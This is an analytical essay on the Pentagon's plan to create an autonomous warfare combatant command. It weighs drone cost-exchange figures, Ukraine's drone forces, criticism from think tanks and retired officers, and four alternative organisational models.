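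In December, Vincent described Project Agincourt's task as combining the military's "scattered drone efforts" under one four-star headquarters. Complaints that these efforts were scattered predate Hegseth's plan. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that RASCOM, the robotic command the Senate committee proposed, could address criticism that the Pentagon's drone programmes were "too disparate and scattered". Senator Wicker, the committee's chairman, hoped RASCOM would "standardize the way the entire armed services use unmanned systems in combat".

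Software is the clearest example of how scattered the military's autonomy efforts are. In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande write that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have their own project for linking sensors to weapons, even though the Pentagon chose the Maven Smart System as the common backbone in March 2026. Drone manufacturers also ship control software that works only with their own products. An Army surveillance drone could therefore find a target that a nearby Navy attack drone is well placed to hit, but have no easy way to pass it on.

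West and Strasiser blame institutions for the slow start. In their October letter, quoted in IANS's *US plans new command for autonomous warfare* (2026), they compare drones with tanks. The Army tried to create a unified mechanised force in 1928, but it didn't last. For most of the next twelve years, the infantry and the cavalry controlled mechanisation, and each built vehicles for its own way of fighting. In their account, the Army adapted only after German armour had shown its value in 1940.

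This history supports giving a new weapon its own organisation, but gives less guidance on what kind. The Army created the Armored Force within its own ranks in July 1940. The force trained and equipped tank units for other commanders to use, and by 1944 it had shrunk to a training centre because tanks had become ordinary equipment. The Armored Force was closer to the transitional command the Senate committee's staff described than to the lasting institution Hegseth wants.

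The services' record is also more mixed than the comparison implies. In February 2024 the Army cancelled a new scout helicopter after spending about $2 billion on it, citing lessons from Ukraine and the growing value of drones. Bondar and Mande still think a cross-service body could give up old systems more readily than the services can on their own. They are probably right about the most expensive systems, because an admiral who trades a destroyer for several thousand unmanned boats also loses a crew, a captain's post and the support of the members of Congress who represent the shipyard.

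### The cost exchange in October 2025

The approved mission commits AUTOWARCOM to "winning the cost exchange", and Russia's bombing of Ukrainian cities shows how a defender could lose it. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, according to CSIS. Analysts commonly put the price of a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000. A PAC-3 MSE, the most advanced interceptor for the Patriot system, costs the US Army around $4 million. The small interceptor drones Ukraine has developed to ram or blow up Shaheds in flight cost a few thousand dollars.

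The table applies mid-range prices to that month's drones. It assumes that one Patriot missile or two interceptor drones would stop each Shahed.

| | Price each | Cost for 5,300 Shaheds |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed-type drone | $35,000 | $186 million |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $4 million | $21.2 billion |
| Interceptor drone, two per Shahed | $3,000 | $32 million |

Defenders spend about 114 times as much as the attacker when they shoot down drones with Patriots, but the attacker spends almost six times as much as they do when they use interceptor drones. The supply of Patriots would also run out before money did, because Lockheed Martin delivered only about 600 PAC-3 MSE missiles in 2025. Shooting down one month of Russian drones with them would have used up nearly nine years of production at that rate. Ukraine therefore saves its Patriots mainly for ballistic missiles and uses guns, jamming and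 cheap interceptors against drones.

The ratio doesn't count the damage the drone would have done. A $4 million missile is worth its price if it saves a power station or a barracks full of people. West and Strasiser partly account for this by asking that each dollar reduce either "cost-per-kill or risk-to-force". Risk to American personnel can also be very expensive. CSIS reports that after Iran shot down an American F-15E on 2 April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, none of which would have been sent to recover a drone.

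All this is a good argument for buying cheap drones and interceptors in large numbers, but it has little bearing on who should command them. A $3,000 interceptor improves the cost exchange by the same amount whether the Army, JIATF-401 or a new four-star headquarters orders it.

### What Ukraine did to adapt faster

Hegseth's argument from Ukraine is about how fast militaries adapt, and good evidence supports the gap he describes. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (Petraeus and Flanagan 2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, reports that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks and its hardware every few weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine. (Petraeus is a retired American general and former CIA director.) The essay estimates that Ukraine assembled about 3.5 million drones in 2025, compared with 300,000 to 400,000 a year in the United States.

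Comparing update times is a little unfair because doctrine and software are different things, but crews that get new equipment every month and a new manual every year and a half will each have to invent their own tactics. Petraeus and Flanagan worry most that nobody is in charge of turning these tactics into a common way of fighting. In March they wrote that the United States had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations and that "no major command has been tasked with developing one".

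AUTOWARCOM could take on that task, but most of their specific remedies wouldn't need the command. They want to let regional commanders publish provisional guidance without waiting for the full doctrine process, station the people who develop concepts with front-line units, and add autonomous operations to existing war games and staff college courses. They also call for dedicated units built around teams of people and machines, which the services could form.

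### Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces

The nearest foreign model is Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered their creation in February 2024 as a branch of the armed forces separate from the army, navy and air force. Robert Brovdi, who had built one of the best-known volunteer drone units of the war, replaced their first commander, Vadym Sukharevskyi, in June 2025.

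In American terms, Ukraine's drone branch is part service and part fighting command. It recruits and trains drone crews and has its own brigades and regiments, which fight along the front and strike targets far behind it. Ukraine doesn't separate raising forces from using them as strictly as the United States has since 1986, so the branch could do both without a special law on purchasing powers.

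Brovdi has claimed that his troops make up about 2 percent of Ukraine's military and account for roughly a third of Russian losses. If that is approximately right, concentrating skilled crews in one organisation has worked very well, but the figure comes from the branch itself and probably reflects selection. The branch absorbed several of Ukraine's best drone units, whose crews would have done well in any organisation. Drones were also not enough to stop Russia, which continued to take ground slowly through 2025 while Ukraine struggled to find infantry.

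Much of the adaptation Americans admire also happened outside the new branch. Drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and most Ukrainian drone crews serve in ordinary brigades. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, began in 2016, eight years before the branch existed, as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas. Ukraine's digital ministry set up the scheme in which units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on equipment.

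The same is true of an attack near Kharkiv in December 2024, which Petraeus and Flanagan describe as reportedly the first offensive operation to use only unmanned systems. The 13th Brigade of the National Guard, which is separate from the Unmanned Systems Forces, carried it out. Remotely controlled ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on Russian positions while drones watched and bombed from above. The brigade's pilots coordinated the machines by watching shared video feeds. No Ukrainian soldier was exposed in the initial assault, and infantry later moved in to hold the ground.

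Ukraine's experience therefore supports spreading money and engineers among many units more than it supports putting drones under one commander. Hegseth wants to do both. West and Strasiser seem to recognise that one headquarters can't choose everyone's equipment, writing that "the ideal Pacific portfolio is not right for Europe".

### From a sub-unified command to a full one

Hegseth promised a sub-unified command in April 2026 and announced a full one in September. In the parts of the speech, the October letter and the November memo that reporters have quoted, he and his aides explain why they want a command but don't compare a full command with a sub-unified one. The Pentagon also released a document on Project Agincourt's "pathway" to AUTOWARCOM on the day of the speech, and *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) links to it. Any public explanation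 of the change is most likely to be in that document.

The change may also have been smaller than it looked. Miller's April article already pointed to a full command, and The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* refers to a "transition to a unified command for autonomy", though neither is strong evidence of what Hegseth had decided.

Anything beyond this is inference, but the size of the budget is a plausible practical reason for creating a full combatant command. Even spread over five years, the Pentagon's request for DAWG would equal about three-quarters of Special Operations Command's budget each year. Special Operations Command was the obvious parent for a sub-unified command, but its commander would then have had to spend much of his time on drones for ordinary infantry.

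A separate command would also give the head of AUTOWARCOM the rank to take disputes straight to Hegseth and meet the service chiefs as an equal. This matters if the services are reluctant to change.

Buying powers are a weaker explanation, because Congress gave Cyber Command limited buying powers while it was still a sub-unified command. Hegseth could have asked for similar powers without creating a twelfth combatant command.

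Politics may have helped. By September the Senate committee had already backed a full command, and the idea had some Democratic support. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, voted against the defense bill but told reporters that he supported its provision on the new command, according to Defense One. Hegseth could therefore propose something larger than in April with less risk of a fight. Prestige may also have mattered, since a secretary who promises "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" probably finds a four-star command more attractive than a subordinate one, but no public evidence shows that it decided the matter.

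### A kind of equipment or a mission?

Most of the detailed criticism dates from June and July 2026 and concerns RASCOM, but much of it applies to AUTOWARCOM too. The central objection is that autonomy is a means of doing many jobs rather than a job in itself. Autonomy Global's *A Drone Combatant Command*, an opinion article, points out that existing commands have either a region or a lasting mission, such as nuclear deterrence or transport. There is no Artillery Command, although every army uses artillery. The article argues that if drones get a four-star headquarters because they are everywhere, artificial intelligence should qualify for one too.

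This argument does not fit every existing command. Special Operations Command has neither a region nor a domain, and Congress created it largely because the services had neglected its units. Critics could reply that drones, unlike commandos, are becoming normal equipment. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, made this point in Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*. He expects many robotic systems to become part of a soldier's personal kit, which would not need a combatant command.

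The practical form of the objection is more serious. The Air & Space Forces Association (AFA, 2026) wrote to the Senate committee's leaders on 30 June that a separate command would slow the development of unmanned systems. It argued that drone engineers should coordinate with those working on crewed aircraft. It quoted David Deptula, a retired Air Force general at its Mitchell Institute, who warned of "a new seam in command and control" between autonomous weapons and the commanders responsible for winning the battle.

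Suppose Central Command plans an attack in which a destroyer, two fighters and the Navy's unmanned boats must all arrive within a few minutes of each other. If a headquarters in another part of the world controls the boats, Central Command has to request them, and they may arrive late. An enemy could exploit the delay.

The Senate committee's proposal largely avoids this problem, because the regional commander would normally control the robotic forces in the region. Hegseth has not published an equivalent rule for AUTOWARCOM. Until he does, Deptula's warning applies more to Hegseth's plan than to the bill Deptula was criticising.

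Some of the critics' examples fit less well because they involve heavy drones outside the portfolio that West now manages. If AUTOWARCOM inherits that portfolio unchanged, the Air Force will keep these aircraft. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force brigadier general, told Autonomy Global that the service's new Collaborative Combat Aircraft must work closely with its fighters and bombers. Mark Loeben, a retired major general, recalled that his MQ-9 drone unit often had to coordinate with three combatant commands and the Joint Staff before it could consult its own Air Force superiors.

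The critics have interests of their own. AFA exists to promote the Air Force and the Space Force, so it could be expected to oppose a rival claim on the Air Force's drones. Responsible Statecraft notes that weapons contractors help fund the Mitchell Institute. Even so, the objection about divided control makes sense.

Existing commands are also setting up their own drone and autonomous warfare units without waiting for AUTOWARCOM. In December 2025 Central Command announced a task force equipped with attack drones that cost about $35,000 each, roughly the price of the Shaheds they resemble. Southern Command's autonomous warfare organisation is to work against cartels and help after natural disasters, according to Joint Base San Antonio. James Poss, a retired Air Force major general, argued in Autonomy Global for the traditional arrangement, in which the services solve the shortage of drones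 and the regional commanders use them. That division of labour is legally sound, but it assumes that the services will solve the shortage, and Hegseth's case depends on the claim that they haven't.

### One more headquarters and fewer generals

In his speech at Quantico, Hegseth announced the new command and doubled his target for cutting generals and admirals to 20 percent. He had ordered the original 10 percent cut in May 2025, and NPR's *Leaning into culture war flashpoints, Hegseth says he has transformed U.S. military* (2026) reports his claim that he had already achieved it. Outsiders can't easily check his progress since then. *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?* (Myers, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that neither his office nor the services would comment on meeting the new target.

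Months earlier, when RASCOM was the only such proposal, Justin Logan of the libertarian Cato Institute had told Responsible Statecraft that creating "another place to park a four-star and his buddies" contradicted Hegseth's own complaints about bloat. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, another think tank sceptical of military expansion, expected the headquarters to duplicate others' work.

Creating a new command while cutting generals and admirals looks less contradictory when the posts are counted. The military had roughly 800 generals and admirals on active duty before the cuts, so a 20 percent reduction would remove about 160. If, for illustration, AUTOWARCOM and its component commands needed 15, they would add back less than a tenth of the number removed. The four-star post would be harder to offset because there are only a few dozen of those.

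The plan to cut the number of combatant commands from eleven to eight conflicts more directly with adding one. The Pentagon has not carried out the plan, and its status is unclear. Hegseth could in principle merge some regional headquarters while adding a functional one. Loeben, however, wants fewer functional commands, which have expensive permanent staffs.

Cancian's CSIS assessment of 20 October covers seven of Hegseth's initiatives, including drone acquisition, the management of senior officers, the buying of older weapons, supply chains and bases. He expects "a long process" for all seven, which is a reason to doubt that the cuts and the new headquarters will arrive at the same time. A new command can add posts in its first year, while officers leave more gradually through retirement or cancelled promotions.

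Critics also worry about what the command would do once it was secure. Gary Sampson, a retired Marine Corps officer, told Responsible Statecraft that it would face the usual incentives to expand its mission. Logan expected it to become "a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems". Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center thought people with a stake in the command would keep it alive. The permanence Hegseth argued for would protect the command from a hostile defense secretary, but would also keep it going after it stopped being useful.

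Grazier also warned that if an enemy finds a way to disrupt the robots, American troops may have forgotten how to fight without them. No reorganisation would answer this objection. A command whose purpose is to promote unmanned systems would be poorly placed to notice the problem, while Central Command or the Army would have more reason to keep practising with the radios off.

### Four alternatives

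Hegseth had other ways to deal with the problems he described, and he has already tried one of them briefly.

| Alternative | Problem it would address best | Problem it would mostly leave |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger programme office | Scattered programmes and high prices | Tactics and the use of forces |
| A sub-unified command | Slow adaptation in a limited force | Duplicate buying by the services |
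| Leaving drones to the services | Getting drones into ordinary units | Protection of established weapons |
| A separate corps | Protection of established weapons | Coordination with crewed forces |

The programme office, DRPM-UxS, already exists, and its powers address most of the complaints about scattered efforts and cost. Hegseth announced the command only three months after creating the office, before it had a publicly named director, so the office's record is too short to show that such an office is too weak. The office does lack authority over forces. Autonomy Global proposes filling that gap with joint task forces and teams drawn from several organisations, which the Pentagon could disband when drones no longer needed special treatment.

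A sub-unified command would add forces and commanders who could change tactics as well as equipment. Inside Government Contracts said in May that it might become DAWG's operational counterpart, deploying what the drone office developed. Under Special Operations Command, it could have used that command's existing contracting powers without waiting for Congress. Bondar and Mande also saw promise in a sub-unified command built around DAWG. They wanted it to produce government-owned software that could control any approved drone, whichever service bought it. The same organisation could then give the Gulf boats both new software and tested tactics.

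The Pentagon could have started the new command under an existing one and promoted it later. Cyber Command spent eight years under Strategic Command before it became a full combatant command, and in that time the Pentagon learned what a cyber headquarters needed. Hegseth has chosen to skip this stage, which gives the new command full rank sooner but means the Pentagon can't test the idea before committing to a full command.

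Leaving drones to the services makes most sense if drones are becoming ordinary equipment. The Army has moved quickly. Demarest reports that the memo creating its new autonomy command also requires the Army to design units around autonomous systems in at least six areas, including aviation, armour and supply. It puts one executive in charge of buying them and extends two drone specialties to all applicable units. But acting Army Secretary Adam Telle's memo is dated the day after Hegseth's speech, and Telle said Hegseth had "made it clear" that the inertia must end. This suggests that the services can move fast when Hegseth pushes them, but it doesn't show that they would have done so alone or that the Army's choices will match the Navy's.

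The most far-reaching option is a separate corps. *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command* (Waterman, 2025) describes one proposal, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It called for a Digital Warfare Corps, essentially a new service, to supply specialists to a Digital Command. That command would replace Cyber Command and take over electronic warfare and influence operations. The think tank grouped these jobs because it sees sensors, artificial intelligence and autonomy as parts of one system, in which better sensors supply data, software turns the data into decisions, and autonomous weapons carry them out.

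This grouping could help the jammed boats because the people who study enemy jamming and the people who send data to the boats would work for the same commander. A corps would also give its members a career that didn't depend on officers whose own experience was with ships or fighters. But it would need an act of Congress, years of recruiting and another set of headquarters, and the boats would still have to sail with the Navy.

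The same think tank also proposed a command closer to AUTOWARCOM, a Joint Warfighting and Innovation Command that would develop concepts, control money and try out new technology for the whole military. Its budget would eventually be 1 percent of defense spending. At the $1.15 trillion in the fiscal 2027 defense bill, that would be $11.5 billion a year, slightly more than one year's share of the Pentagon's five-year request for DAWG. Because this command would cover innovation in general, it could drop drones when something better came along, whereas AUTOWARCOM would have to argue for its own closure to do the same.
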